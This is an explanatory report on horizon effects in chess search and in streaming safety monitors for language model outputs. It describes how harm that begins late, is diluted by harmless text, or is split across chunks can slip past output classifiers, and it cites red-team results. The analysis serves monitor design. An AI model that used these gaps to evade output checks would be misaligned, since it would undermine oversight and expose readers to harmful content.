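# Horizon effects when judging the safety of partial model outputs

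## What does it mean to judge an answer that is still being written?

A horizon effect is an error that occurs when an evaluation stops at some point and ignores what comes after. The term comes from computer chess, where a program that searched only a few moves ahead could rate a position as good even though it led to a serious loss one move beyond the search. The same error could affect the safety systems around language models, because many of them score an answer for harm while the model is still writing it. If an answer is harmless for two hundred words and harmful after that, a score given at word one hundred covers only harmless text.

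### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, units that are each a word or part of a word. From the user's request and everything written so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software that runs the model picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. In symbols, with $x$ for the request and $y_t$ for the token at position $t$:

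$$y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$$

OpenAI's developer guide shows a joke arriving in pieces, first "Why", then "don't", then "scientists", and so on to the exclamation mark.

The text written so far is the prefix, and any text that could follow it is a continuation. A single prefix has many possible continuations. If the prefix is a question about why scientists don't trust atoms, the most likely continuation is the punchline, but a paragraph on measurement error could also follow. Someone who checks the answer at token 100 can't inspect token 220, because it hasn't been chosen yet and many different tokens could appear there.

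Products could wait until an answer is complete before showing it, and OpenAI's programming interface does this by default. But long answers take time, and streaming, which means sending text as the model produces it, lets the reader start before the answer is finished. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba about a safety classifier for streamed text, describes streaming as becoming the dominant way to serve language models. This matters for safety because the reader may already have read most of a streamed answer by the time it is finished.

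### What a monitor does

A monitor, also called a guard, guardrail or moderator, is a classifier that scores a model's output for harm and can stop it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure formally. At a checkpoint, the monitor reads the request and the current prefix, computes a probability that the text is unsafe, and compares it with a threshold that the operator sets in advance. If the probability is below the threshold, the system releases the text and the model continues. Otherwise, the system blocks the text or has it revised.

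The timing of the checkpoints remains open. A monitor can check an answer of $T$ tokens after every token, which takes $T$ checks, or only once, at the end. Yu and colleagues treat these as limiting cases of a single scheme and choose an intermediate option, with checkpoints at the ends of sentences.

Monitor designs differ. The monitor in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator decides whether "controversial" is a reason to stop. *PGuard* has a separate threshold for each category of harm. Scores can also measure different things, such as harm already in the text or harm that is likely to follow. For now, this report treats a score as an estimate of whether the text so far is harmful.

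A monitor's evaluation window is how much text it reads each time it gives a score, which is separate from how often it gives one. In one setting, *PGuard* gives a score only every ten tokens, but the versions that keep a running summary of the answer update it at every token, so the text between scores still counts. The gap delays a score by at most nine tokens. A monitor with a short window can give a score at every token and still have no information about what the answer said a paragraph earlier.

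### Delay or exposure

A monitor that checks the finished answer has all the evidence it will ever get, but in the meantime the reader must either wait or see text that hasn't been fully checked. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a documentation page for its guardrails software, describes both options. In the default mode, every check finishes before any output appears, so the reader waits longer but sees nothing unsafe that the checks can detect. In the streaming mode, the output goes straight to the reader while the checks run, and OpenAI warns that violating content "may briefly appear" before they trigger. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) use the term "exposure window" for the time that unsafe text is on display before a decision. A product can still withdraw an answer after showing it, but the reader may already have read or copied it.

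Some services stop answers midway. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers monitor the streamed output of its models from Claude 4 onward, and when they intervene, the stream ends with "refusal" as the stated reason. OpenAI's general interface can return moderation scores along with an answer if developers request them, but the scores arrive only once the full output exists, too late to cut a streamed answer short.

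An unfinished answer can look either safer or more harmful than it is, because a monitor checking midway has less text to judge. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about preventing overdoses. A monitor that judges token by token may block it at the words "how to overdose", before the rest of the sentence has made the purpose clear.

### Counting the mistakes

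Suppose a monitor handles 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. The counts below are invented.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless answer | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful answers that the monitor flags: 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 90 of 135, or 67%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

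$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.667 \times 0.9}{0.667 + 0.9} \approx 0.77$$

Papers on monitors quote F1 more than any other figure, but it depends heavily on how common harm is in the test set. If only one answer in a thousand is harmful, the same monitor flags 90 harmful answers and 4,995 harmless ones out of 100,000, and its precision drops below 2%. For a product with mostly innocent users, the false-positive rate is the most important figure, though it also varies with the traffic. The versions of *PGuard* flagged fewer than 0.3% of harmless responses in Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, and between 4.4% and 5.5% in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

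When a monitor runs during generation, one flag anywhere is enough to spoil a good answer. Yu and colleagues therefore count a safe answer as a false positive if the monitor flags it at any prefix, so each additional check is another chance for a false alarm. Some monitors require more than one bad score before they intervene. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) stops the answer only after $k$ tokens have scored as harmful. As $k$ increased, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. A larger $k$ reduces false alarms, but it misses more harm and lets a few more harmful tokens out before the stop.

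In the same paper, Li and colleagues measured how much incomplete text can hurt a classifier's accuracy. They trained a classifier with seven billion parameters on complete answers. It wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless answers when it read them whole, and 37% when they ran it on each growing prefix. A monitor of the same size, trained on labels for individual tokens, wrongly flagged only about 2% while reading prefixes. So most of the extra false flags in that experiment came from using the classifier on a kind of text it had not seen in training, and far fewer came from the missing remainder of the answer.

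None of these measures accounts for when a monitor flags an answer. A monitor that flags a harmful answer at its first bad word has the same recall as one that flags it after the last. Two further quantities account for timing. Onset is the point in an answer where harmful content begins, and exposure is the amount of harmful text a reader has seen before the output stops.

The exact point where an answer becomes harmful is hard to identify. The test data that Kavumba and colleagues used mark the sentence in which the harm begins, but such a sentence usually opens with neutral words, so they count a flag as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. They count later flags as late and answers with no flag as missed. By this standard, a user can still see most of a harmful sentence before an on-time stop.

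### An answer of 300 tokens

Suppose a model writes a 300-token answer about poaching. The first 219 tokens explain why poaching is illegal and what it does to wildlife, and the rest give instructions for doing it. Li and colleagues print a model's answer with this structure, in which the word "However" marks the turn. Suppose also that the model writes 50 tokens a second, that the product shows each token as soon as it is written, and that a monitor needs 20 tokens of the instructions in its window before its score passes the threshold. We can treat the monitor's decision as instantaneous because the monitors that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, and each token here takes 20 milliseconds.

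| What the monitor reads | Harm first in its window | Earliest stop | Harmful tokens shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 100 tokens only | Never | Never | 81 |
| The latest 50, at every token | Token 220 | Token 239 | 20 |
| Everything so far, at every token | Token 220 | Token 239 | 20 |
| The finished text only | After token 300 | After token 300 | 81, or none if the product waits |

The monitor that reads the first 100 tokens finishes two seconds into the answer, 2.4 seconds before the harm begins. It gives the same score to every answer with this opening, whether the rest is about conservation policy or gives instructions for setting snares. A better classifier with the same window would help only if the opening hints that instructions are likely to follow. Without such a hint, it can catch this answer only by also flagging every harmless answer that starts the same way.

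If the monitor reads only the latest 50 tokens, its window contains one harmful token at token 220 and twenty at token 239, where it stops the answer. By then the first 189 tokens have dropped out of the window. That doesn't matter here, because the instructions are harmful whatever came before them. In the text on preventing overdoses, it might cause a false alarm, because the sentence that explained the purpose could be gone. The loss can also hide harm when two passages are harmful only in combination and are too far apart to fit in one window.

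A monitor that rereads everything written so far at each new token also stops the answer at token 239, but bases that decision on more evidence. If it literally rereads every token, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 300 = 45,150 tokens to check a 300-token answer. A running summary like *PGuard*'s avoids most of that computation. The monitor is correct to label the answer "safe" at token 219, because the text up to there is harmless, even though the next token begins the harm.

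The monitor that scores the finished text has the best evidence, including how the answer ends. If the last lines revealed that the instructions were quoted from a court case, with the crucial details wrong, only this monitor would have that information before giving any score. But it has to wait six seconds for the full text, and by then a streamed product has shown the reader all 81 harmful tokens. Holding the answer back prevents this but leaves the reader looking at an empty screen for those six seconds.

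The horizon is the point beyond which an evaluation takes nothing into account. For the first of these monitors, it stays at token 100. For the two that run at every token, it moves forward with the text, so harm that lies beyond it at token 219 is inside it at token 220. This seems to favor continuous checking, though the twenty tokens of exposure were an assumption, and how much they matter depends on the harm. Twenty tokens can easily reveal someone's home address, but may be too little of a long set of instructions to be of use to anyone.

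The published figures on early stopping don't settle this either. Of the unsafe answers *PGuard* caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of their length, and the monitor of Li and colleagues stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. Both numbers measure distance from the start of the answer, not from the onset of harm, so a flag can come early simply because the harm did. In the data on which Kavumba and colleagues tested timing, the harm begins in the first sentence in 91% of the examples. Answers that turn harmful at token 220 are rare there, so the main question remains open, which is whether a monitor misses harm that comes late or still catches it, only later.

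## What is the horizon effect in chess, and how did programmers reduce it?

A chess program has to choose a move long before it can calculate how the game will end, so it looks a few moves ahead, stops, and estimates which side is better off in that position. By the early 1950s, researchers had noticed that stopping there caused strange blunders, and in 1973 the problem was named the horizon effect. Most fixes since then have changed the rules for where a search may stop.

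### Looking ahead a fixed number of moves

Chess programmers count moves in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. A move by White and a reply by Black make two plies. From the current position, a program can list every legal move, then every legal reply to each, and so on. The positions and the moves that connect them form a game tree, with the current position at its root.

The tree soon becomes too large to search to the end. Shannon (1950) estimated in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. That gives roughly a thousand possibilities for one move by each side, and $10^{120}$ for a game of 40 moves. A machine that examined one variation per microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. Programs therefore search only to a certain number of plies, the depth limit, and treat the positions at that depth,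 called the horizon, as if the game ended there.

At the horizon, the program applies a static evaluation, a formula that scores a position without trying any further moves. Shannon's formula was mostly a count of material: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and the number of moves available. The examples below count only material, from the program's side, so 0 means the sides are equal and −5 means the program is a rook down.

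The scores at the horizon then have to determine a move at the root. Minimax does this by assuming that each side always makes the move that is best for it according to those scores. Write $s(P)$ for the static score of position $P$, $Pm$ for the position after move $m$, and $V_d(P)$ for the value of $P$ when $d$ plies remain:

$$V_0(P) = s(P), \qquad V_d(P) = \begin{cases} \max_m V_{d-1}(Pm) & \text{on the program's turn} \\ \min_m V_{d-1}(Pm) & \text{on the opponent's turn} \end{cases}$$

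In a small tree that Shannon drew, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. It doesn't matter how good the other six positions are for White, because Black can avoid them.

A program can get this answer without visiting every position. If one reply already shows that a move is worse than an alternative, the program can skip the remaining replies, a shortcut that programmers call alpha-beta search. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives the smallest number of horizon positions that such a search has to score, for $W$ moves per position and $D$ plies:

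$$W^{\lceil D/2 \rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

With 35 moves per position, the average that Marsland uses, and a limit of six plies, the minimum is 85,749 positions instead of 1.8 billion. The program reaches this minimum only if it tries the best move first at every position. Even then, searching two plies deeper multiplies the work by 35, so faster computers extend the horizon only slowly.

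### Berliner's two effects

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion at correspondence chess, named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). He traced it to the interaction between the static evaluation and the rules for ending the search. In his account, a formula can score settled positions well and a search can calculate its few plies without a mistake, but the program still blunders if the search stops before the position settles. In *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), a doctoral thesis that extends the paper, he explained that for such a program anything "not detectable at evaluation time does not exist".

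The negative horizon effect arises when a program can't prevent a loss but can delay it. A delaying move pushes the loss past the horizon, where the static evaluation no longer counts it, so the search scores the move as if it had prevented the loss.

In Berliner's example, Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop, and a program playing White searches three plies ahead. If the bishop retreats, Black pushes a pawn to attack it again, and the search finds that White will lose the bishop. The program then tries pushing a central pawn to attack a black knight. Black takes the pawn and the bishop retreats, so the search reaches its limit before Black's trapping move on the fourth ply. The program also checks for captures at the end of each line, but this check misses the trapping move because it captures nothing. The search therefore scores the line as saving the bishop and losing only a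 pawn.

On the next turn the threat is still there, and the program searches for another way to delay it. Friedel (2020) replays the example move by move in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a 1983 article that ChessBase republished. The program's second delay is to give up a rook for a bishop. It has now lost three points of material, as much as the threatened bishop was worth, and Black can still trap that bishop. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

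Friedel also retells a comparison by the chess programmer Julio Kaplan. A motorist whose car has broken down at night uses a small flashlight to look for a way through a barbed-wire fence. The motorist sees a gap behind a mud puddle and wades through, but the gap turns out to be a dent in the fence, and the motorist still has to climb over, now in a muddy suit.

In the positive horizon effect, a program takes a gain immediately although it could have had a larger one by waiting, because the larger gain lies beyond the horizon. Berliner shows a position in which White has a pawn close to becoming a queen. Two quiet bishop moves would guarantee the queen, but a three-ply search doesn't reach that far. It does find that pushing the pawn at once forces Black to give up a knight for it, so the program pushes the pawn. White then still has to win with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult.

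In other cases, the program pursues a gain that isn't real. Suppose White wants a knight on a strong central square, but Black can drive it away with a pawn. In a five-ply search, White can exchange a pair of pawns and a pair of rooks, which takes four plies, and then put the knight on the square. Black's pawn move comes on the sixth ply, which the search doesn't reach, so the program makes the exchanges even though the knight will have to retreat a move later.

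Berliner thought that when a program takes a gain too early, the cause is often missing knowledge rather than the search. The program lacks a human player's knowledge that nobody can stop the pawn and that there is no hurry. The negative effect, by contrast, is a fault of the search and its stopping rule.

Programmers often use "horizon effect" to mean only the negative effect. *Which nodes to search?* (1999), David Eppstein's lecture notes from UC Irvine, distinguishes this effect from a simple lack of information. An eight-ply search gives the program little information about a forced checkmate in five moves, so the program does nothing about it. The result is worse if the search finds a forced loss in some lines but not in others, because the program will then give up material to reach the lines where it found no loss.

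In the forum post *Re: What is horizon effect?*, Hyatt (2006), one of the programmers of the former world computer chess champion Cray Blitz, also argues that the search "actively 'uses'" its limit to hide unpleasant things, and that the effect isn't simply a result of searching too shallowly. This requires no intention from the program, because minimax selects the line with the highest score, and a line that ends just before a loss scores higher than one that ends just after it. This selection is also the part of the chess comparison that is least certain to hold for text.

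### A queen and a rook

In an invented position, material is equal and the program's queen has no escape. The opponent needs two moves to win it, a quiet move that attacks it and then the capture, so the queen falls at ply 4. The program can delay this by giving check with a rook, which the opponent has to take. The check and capture use up two plies, so the queen falls at ply 6. The program can then do the same with a knight, which delays the loss to ply 8. It gets nothing in return for any of these pieces.

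| Depth limit | Accept the loss | Give up the rook first | Give up the rook, then the knight | Line with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 plies | −9 | −5 | −8 | Rook first |
| 6 or 7 plies | −9 | −14 | −8 | Rook, then knight |
| 8 plies | −9 | −14 | −17 | Accept the loss |
| True result | −9 | −14 | −17 | Accept the loss |

With a limit of four plies, the program compares −9 with −5 and gives up the rook. The true result of that line is −14, because the program then loses the queen as well. A fifth ply changes nothing, since the queen is captured at ply 6. A six-ply search includes that capture, so giving up the rook alone no longer looks better. But giving up both the rook and the knight scores −8, which is still better than −9, and the true result of that line is −17, three points worse than with the four-ply search.

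In general, suppose that the loss comes at ply $L$, that each delay takes two plies, and that the search reaches $D$ plies, at least as far as $L$. To hide the loss, the program needs

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{D - L}{2} \right\rfloor + 1$$

delays. It makes the mistake whenever $k$ delays are available and together cost less than the loss. Each extra delay raises the price, so depth does help, but cheap delays can hide an expensive loss for a long time. Marsland prints a position in which a bishop attacks Black's queen and Black can put four pawns in the way, one after another. The bishop takes them all. A search of eight plies may still score this as a queen saved for four pawns, and four is also what the formula gives if the queen would otherwise fall at ply 2.

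An eight-ply search gets the invented position right. But if the queen falls at ply 8 instead of ply 4, the eight-ply search makes the same mistake the four-ply search did, because sacrificing a single rook is enough to push the loss past the search limit. Whatever the limit, some losses will lie just inside it, and a program that can delay one of them by two plies will score it as avoided.

### Stopping only where it is quiet

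A program could reduce the problem by not stopping its search in the middle of something, such as an exchange of pieces. Shannon had already pointed out that this kind of evaluation works only in "relatively quiescent positions". When White starts an exchange of queens, White is nine points ahead for one ply, until Black takes back, so a score from that moment is meaningless. Alan Turing, in a 1953 paper that Marsland cites, used "dead" for positions that a program can safely score. Both words describe a position where the next moves are unlikely to overturn the evaluation.

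Shannon also proposed a rough test of whether a position is settled enough to score. A position fails if a piece of lower value attacks a more valuable one, if some piece has more attackers than defenders, or if certain checks are possible. The program would follow each line until it reached a position that passed, searching at least two moves and at most about ten. Combined with dropping pointless moves early, this made up what Shannon called a type B strategy. A type A strategy tries every move to a fixed depth and stops there, even if one side is in check. Shannon calculated that searching three moves for each side this way would mean scoring about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at a microsecond each.

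Turing's version followed only captures, according to Eppstein's notes, and the method that programs adopted is close to it. In quiescence search, the program first searches every move to the depth limit, as in type A. Where it would then have applied the static evaluation, it runs a second, much narrower search:

1. Compute the static score of the position.
2. Let the side to move keep that score and stop.
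3. Also try each capture, and apply the same procedure to the position after it.
4. Return whichever result is best for the side to move. If there are no captures, return the static score.

Writing $Q(P)$ for the result and $c$ for a capture:

$$Q(P) = \begin{cases} \max\left(s(P),\ \max_c Q(Pc)\right) & \text{on the program's turn} \\ \min\left(s(P),\ \min_c Q(Pc)\right) & \text{on the opponent's turn} \end{cases}$$

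The main search now uses $V_0(P) = Q(P)$ in place of $s(P)$.

Suppose the main search ends with the program's queen taking a pawn that another pawn protects. The static score is +1. The opponent moves next and can either accept that score or take the queen, which lowers it to −8. The minimum is −8, so the main search rejects the capture.

The option to stop in step 2 is called standing pat. The Chessprogramming wiki traces the term to poker, where it means keeping a hand without drawing more cards. The option is necessary because chess rarely forces a player to capture. If the only capture on the program's turn were a queen taking a protected pawn, a search without this option would return −8, even though the program could have made another move. Standing pat assumes that at least one quiet move keeps the score at least as good as it is now. This is usually true, but the assumption can fail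 when the side to move is in check, and it fails in the rare positions where every move makes things worse.

A chain of captures has to end because each capture removes a piece, but quiescence search has no depth limit of its own, and Eppstein warns that it can visit a huge number of positions. Including checks makes it more accurate, since a check can lead to mate or win a piece. But checks don't remove pieces, so a series of them can go on forever. The Chessprogramming wiki notes that most checking sequences are also pointless, and programs that include checks usually do so only in the first few plies of the quiescence search. Every kind of move that a programmer adds to the quiescence search leaves less time for the main search.

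Quiescence search does not help in the invented position at a limit of four plies. In the line where the rook is lost first, the opponent's quiet attack on the queen is the fourth ply. The program then has no useful capture, so it stands pat at −5, even though no quiet move can keep that score by saving the queen.

### Searching some lines further

Another fix is to extend the main search in lines where something seems unresolved. Berliner describes an early version in Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program. Whenever the search found a new best line, the program looked two plies further along it to check that the reason for preferring it still held. In the example with the bishop, this is enough to find the trapping move. But two extra plies reveal only threats the opponent can carry out in a single move, and Berliner concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" could not deal with the effect.

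Later programs extended the search when a line contained moves that cause delays. Hyatt says the two most common are checks and captures. A player in check must respond, even if they were about to take a queen, so a check and its answer use up two plies without changing the threat. A program with check extensions searches one ply deeper for each check in the line. Recapture extensions add a ply when one side takes a piece and the other takes back. *General terms*, a glossary for the chess engine Stockfish, distinguishes two forms of check extension, one for the move that gives check and one for the move that escapes it.

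Using both forms instead of one makes a difference in the invented position. The search limit in all four rows is four plies before extensions.

| Rules | Accept the loss | Rook first | Rook, then knight | Line with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static score at the limit | −9 | −5 | −8 | Rook first |
| With quiescence search | −9 | −5 | −8 | Rook first |
| And one extra ply per check | −9 | −14 | −8 | Rook, then knight |
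| And two extra plies per check | −9 | −14 | −17 | Accept the loss |

With one extra ply per check, the line that sacrifices only the rook runs for five plies. It ends on the opponent's turn with the queen under attack, so quiescence search tries the capture and the score drops to −14. The line with both sacrifices contains two checks and runs for six plies. It ends on the program's turn, and the program stands pat at −8. The search now detects that sacrificing the rook alone only delays the loss of the queen, but it still misses this when both pieces are sacrificed, because each check and its reply use two plies and the extension restores only one. With two extra plies per check, both lines run until the opponent takes the queen, and the program accepts the loss.

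A program that searches one ply deeper for every delaying move may never finish, because a line of endless checks would keep extending the search. Eppstein's notes describe a way to prevent this: count each ply as 24 units and make every extension smaller than 24, so that each move uses up at least one unit and the search must end. The programmer can choose larger extensions for some kinds of moves than for others.

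A quiet move can be just as forcing as a check or capture, but it is harder to recognize. Singular extensions, which Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu introduced in 1988, apply to any kind of move. If one move in a position is much better than all the others, the program searches it more deeply, because the position's score depends on that move and a mistake about it matters more than usual. The drawback is that the program also has to search the alternatives to establish that they are worse. According to Eppstein's notes, Deep Blue or its predecessors used singular extensions.

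### What these repairs miss

In 1991 Marsland still called the horizon effect an "unresolved defect" that all programs showed, though it was less apparent in those with better quiescence searches. The quiescence methods of the time were poor at handling mate threats and forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Both usually begin with a move that captures nothing, like the move that traps Berliner's bishop.

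One way to reduce the effect is to add the missing knowledge to the static evaluation formula. According to Eppstein's notes, if the formula recognizes a trapped bishop and counts it as lost, the search gains nothing by delaying the capture. But this works only for the patterns the formula covers.

Slow plans are harder for programs to find. Berliner gives an endgame in which White wins by walking the king around the side of the board to attack undefended pawns. A program of the time, searching five plies, would move the king to the most central square it could reach, because its formula rewarded central kings. On the next turn it would have no better square and would have to step back. The winning walk brings no gain within five plies and includes no captures or checks, so quiescence search and check extensions would not extend the search along it.

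Some forcing sequences are too long to search to the end. Berliner cites a 19-ply checkmate, starting with a queen sacrifice, that a former world champion found while playing 20 games at once. A program of the time, searching five plies, would find only that it had lost its queen. The check extensions of later programs would help here.

Berliner's own solution was to remove the difference between the two searches. If the same rules decide which moves the program tries before and after the limit, it can't gain anything by pushing a problem from one search into the other. His program CAPS-II had no fixed depth in the usual sense. It used descriptions of threats to pick between 1.5 and 3 relevant moves per position, and regularly reached ten plies when the best programs reached five. It solved many tactical problems that other programs couldn't, but it didn't play a good complete game.

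Selective search did worse in competition. At the 1980 world computer chess championship, Belle, which had special chess hardware, tied with Chaos, one of the last programs to search selectively, and then beat it convincingly in a playoff. Marsland took this as perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge.

Searching deeper has also made the effect much rarer, although it can't eliminate it in principle. Friedel describes a position that Black wins easily by letting White take a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s gave up four pawns to save the rook and ended up with a draw. In 2020, Friedel couldn't reproduce the mistake with a chess engine running in a web browser, even after limiting it to a thousandth of a second per move. Hyatt similarly says that the effect was very common in the 1970s at search depths of four or five plies, and that by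 2006 it was still there but far less obvious.

### What a leading engine does now

Stockfish is a free chess engine and one of the strongest in the world. Stockfish 19, from 2026, gained up to 44 points over the previous version on Elo, the rating scale for chess players. A 2025 copy of Stockfish's search code includes a quiescence search, described in a code comment as a way "to fight this horizon effect". *Quiescent Search* (2026), a programmer's blog post, goes through the same function.

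When the remaining depth reaches zero, Stockfish starts the quiescence search. If the side to move isn't in check, it may stand pat on the static score, which now comes from a neural network instead of a hand-written formula like Shannon's. The search then tries captures. After the first two, it generally skips any that don't give check, promote a pawn or recapture on the square where the opponent has just moved. It also skips captures that lose too much in a quick count of the trades that would follow. If the side to move is in check, it can't stand pat, and the search considers moves of any kind that get out of check. In this version, the quiescence search no longer includes quiet moves that give check.

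The main search relies on singular extensions and has no separate check extension either. To test a promising move, Stockfish searches the alternatives to about half the remaining depth. If they all score worse than that move by a certain margin, Stockfish extends the search of the move by one to three plies, depending on the size of the gap. If an alternative does about as well, it may shorten the search by two or three plies instead. These extensions apply only up to twice the nominal search depth, to keep the search from "getting stuck", according to a comment in the code.

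Stockfish therefore has no single horizon. It follows some lines well past the nominal depth and cuts others short, including many moves late in its list of candidates. If a shortened search gives a better result than expected, Stockfish searches that move again at greater depth. Shortening searches helps it reach such depths, but can also make it miss slow plans. The first move of such a plan is often quiet and brings no immediate gain, so a shortened search may end before it shows any benefit and fail to trigger the deeper search.

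## When can harm be put off until after a safety check?

Harm late in an output can get past a monitor completely, or the monitor can catch it only after the reader has seen some of it.

| Arrangement | What happens to harm that starts late |
|---|---|
| Scoring stops after the first $k$ tokens | The monitor misses it |
| The window slides along and drops old text | The monitor catches it if the late passage is harmful by itself, and misses it if the harm depends on text that has dropped out |
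| The score is an average over the text | The monitor misses it if the passage is short compared with the text before it, and otherwise catches it late |
| The monitor scores pieces separately | The monitor misses it if no single piece is harmful |
| The reader sees the text before the check | The monitor catches it, but late |

A monitor that reads only the first $k$ tokens can't separate answers that share an opening, as with the poaching answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in training monitors for Anthropic's models. Their labels covered whole conversations, so ordinary training would have pushed the score toward 0.5 throughout a harmless opening shared by one harmful and one harmless answer. They changed the training so that the monitor could rate such an opening as harmless and react when the harm appears, which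 works only if the monitor is still reading at that point.

Sliding windows are common in practice. For example, NVIDIA's software for adding safety checks to language models checks an answer in chunks of 200 tokens by default and carries over 50 tokens from one chunk to the next, according to its documentation page *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. Two passages more than 250 tokens apart are therefore never in the same check.

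Under the same defaults, each chunk reaches the reader before the check runs. If harm begins at the start of a chunk, up to 200 tokens of it (four seconds of text at 50 tokens a second) may be on the screen when the check starts. Yu and colleagues avoid this by showing each sentence only after their monitor clears it, while the model writes the next one.

### How harmless text dilutes a score

Some monitors give every token its own score and then combine the scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several ways to do this. Write $s_i$ for the score of token $i$, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. After $t$ tokens, the monitor can use the mean, the maximum, or the highest mean over any $T$ tokens in a row:

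$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} s_i, \qquad \max_{i \le t} s_i, \qquad \max_{T \le j \le t}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=j-T+1}^{j} s_i$$

In the 300-token answer about poaching, the harm starts at token 220. Suppose each harmless token scores 0.1, each harmful one scores 0.9, and the monitor flags the answer when the combined score reaches 0.5. The table also includes an answer with the same harmless and harmful passages in reverse order, and a harmless answer with one token mistakenly scored 0.9.

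| Rule | Harm at tokens 220–300 | Harm at tokens 1–81 | Harmless, one stray 0.9 at token 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of everything so far | Never flags | Flags at token 1 | Never flags |
| Maximum so far | Flags at token 220 | Flags at token 1 | False alarm at token 150 |
| Highest 16-token mean | Flags at token 227 | Flags at token 16 | Never flags |

By the end of the first answer, the mean has risen only to 0.32. It would take 219 harmful tokens to reach 0.5, the same as the number of harmless tokens before them. When the harm comes first, the mean exceeds the threshold immediately. The two answers contain the same passages, so the monitor misses the harm in one of them only because it comes late.

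Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they monitor. Probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, and training on long inputs cost more than ten times as much for similar results. One of their solutions was to use the maximum score instead of the average, so that a short harmful passage counts fully however much harmless text surrounds it. They tested this on users' requests, not on answers. With a maximum, a single stray score can stop a good answer, so Cunningham and colleagues average over 16 tokens during training.

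Many monitors are language models that read the whole text and return one verdict, with no explicit averaging. Harmless text dilutes their scores too. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful samples inside harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 monitors on the result. The monitors caught 76% of the harmful samples when the total length was 256 words, and 25% when it was 32,768 words.

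Long texts might be difficult for these monitors even without dilution. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated each harmful sample until it filled the same length, leaving no harmless text. Recall then fell only from 85% to 68%, so dilution explains most of the loss. In another test, they hid everything except the harmful sample from six of the monitors, and recall rose from 48% to 70%. When they instead kept an equal amount of random filler, recall fell to 24%. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) similarly reports that, with the number of harmful sentences fixed, models found fewer of them as the number of harmless sentences grew.

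Most of this loss occurs at lengths well beyond an ordinary chat answer. The monitors in *LongGuard* lost 50 percentage points in total, roughly 12 of them by about 1,000 words. The position of the harm mattered little in short answers, but in long ones the monitors were best at catching harm at the very start.

In principle, more text should never make a monitor worse. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theory of safety checks for AI agents, Ray (2026) considers the lowest false-alarm rate that any decision rule could achieve while missing no more than a given share of violations. Extra information can lower this rate but can't raise it. The losses that Chen and colleagues measured therefore come from how the monitors use long text, and a better monitor could avoid them.

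One remedy is to cut a long text into chunks, score each one separately and flag the whole text if any chunk is harmful. Without chunking, the average F1 of six monitors fell from 83 to 40 between the shortest and longest texts. With a version of chunking that reads the whole text first and then, if necessary, the chunks, the average fell only from 85 to 79. But chunks of 64 to 512 words, the sizes tested, can separate two passages that are harmful only in combination.

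### Harm that no single piece contains

Ray's running example is an assistant that can send email and move money. One rule caps how much it can transfer to any recipient in a day. Suppose the cap is $1,000 and the assistant sends the same person $400 three times in one day. A check that evaluates each transfer alone approves all three, while a check that keeps a daily total for each recipient blocks the third.

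Joined harm in text works the same way, but it's harder to track. One paragraph might name someone's street and a later one the house number, and a monitor can't keep a record of every fact that could matter. Rereading the whole answer solves this if the monitor recognizes that the combination is harmful. But a monitor that starts afresh with each answer can still miss harm spread over several answers.

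Cunningham and colleagues found this kind of weakness in an earlier Anthropic system, in which one classifier read the user's request and another read only the model's output. Some outputs looked harmless unless they were read with the request. The replacement classifier reads the output in the context of the whole conversation. Testers who tried to extract dangerous information found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, so the difference could be due to chance. The time testers needed is better evidence of improvement. They took 100 hours to find the one method that worked on all the test questions in the new system, compared with an average of 27 hours for each of the four in the old one. The new classifier used about 50% more compute.

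### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists have studied for decades which rules a monitor can enforce while a program runs. Their results apply to text if we treat each token as one step of the program.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, represent a rule as the set of all runs that obey it. They call the rule a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at an identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the violation. For text, let $P$ be the set of acceptable answers, $y_{\le t}$ the first $t$ tokens of answer $y$, and $z$ any continuation:

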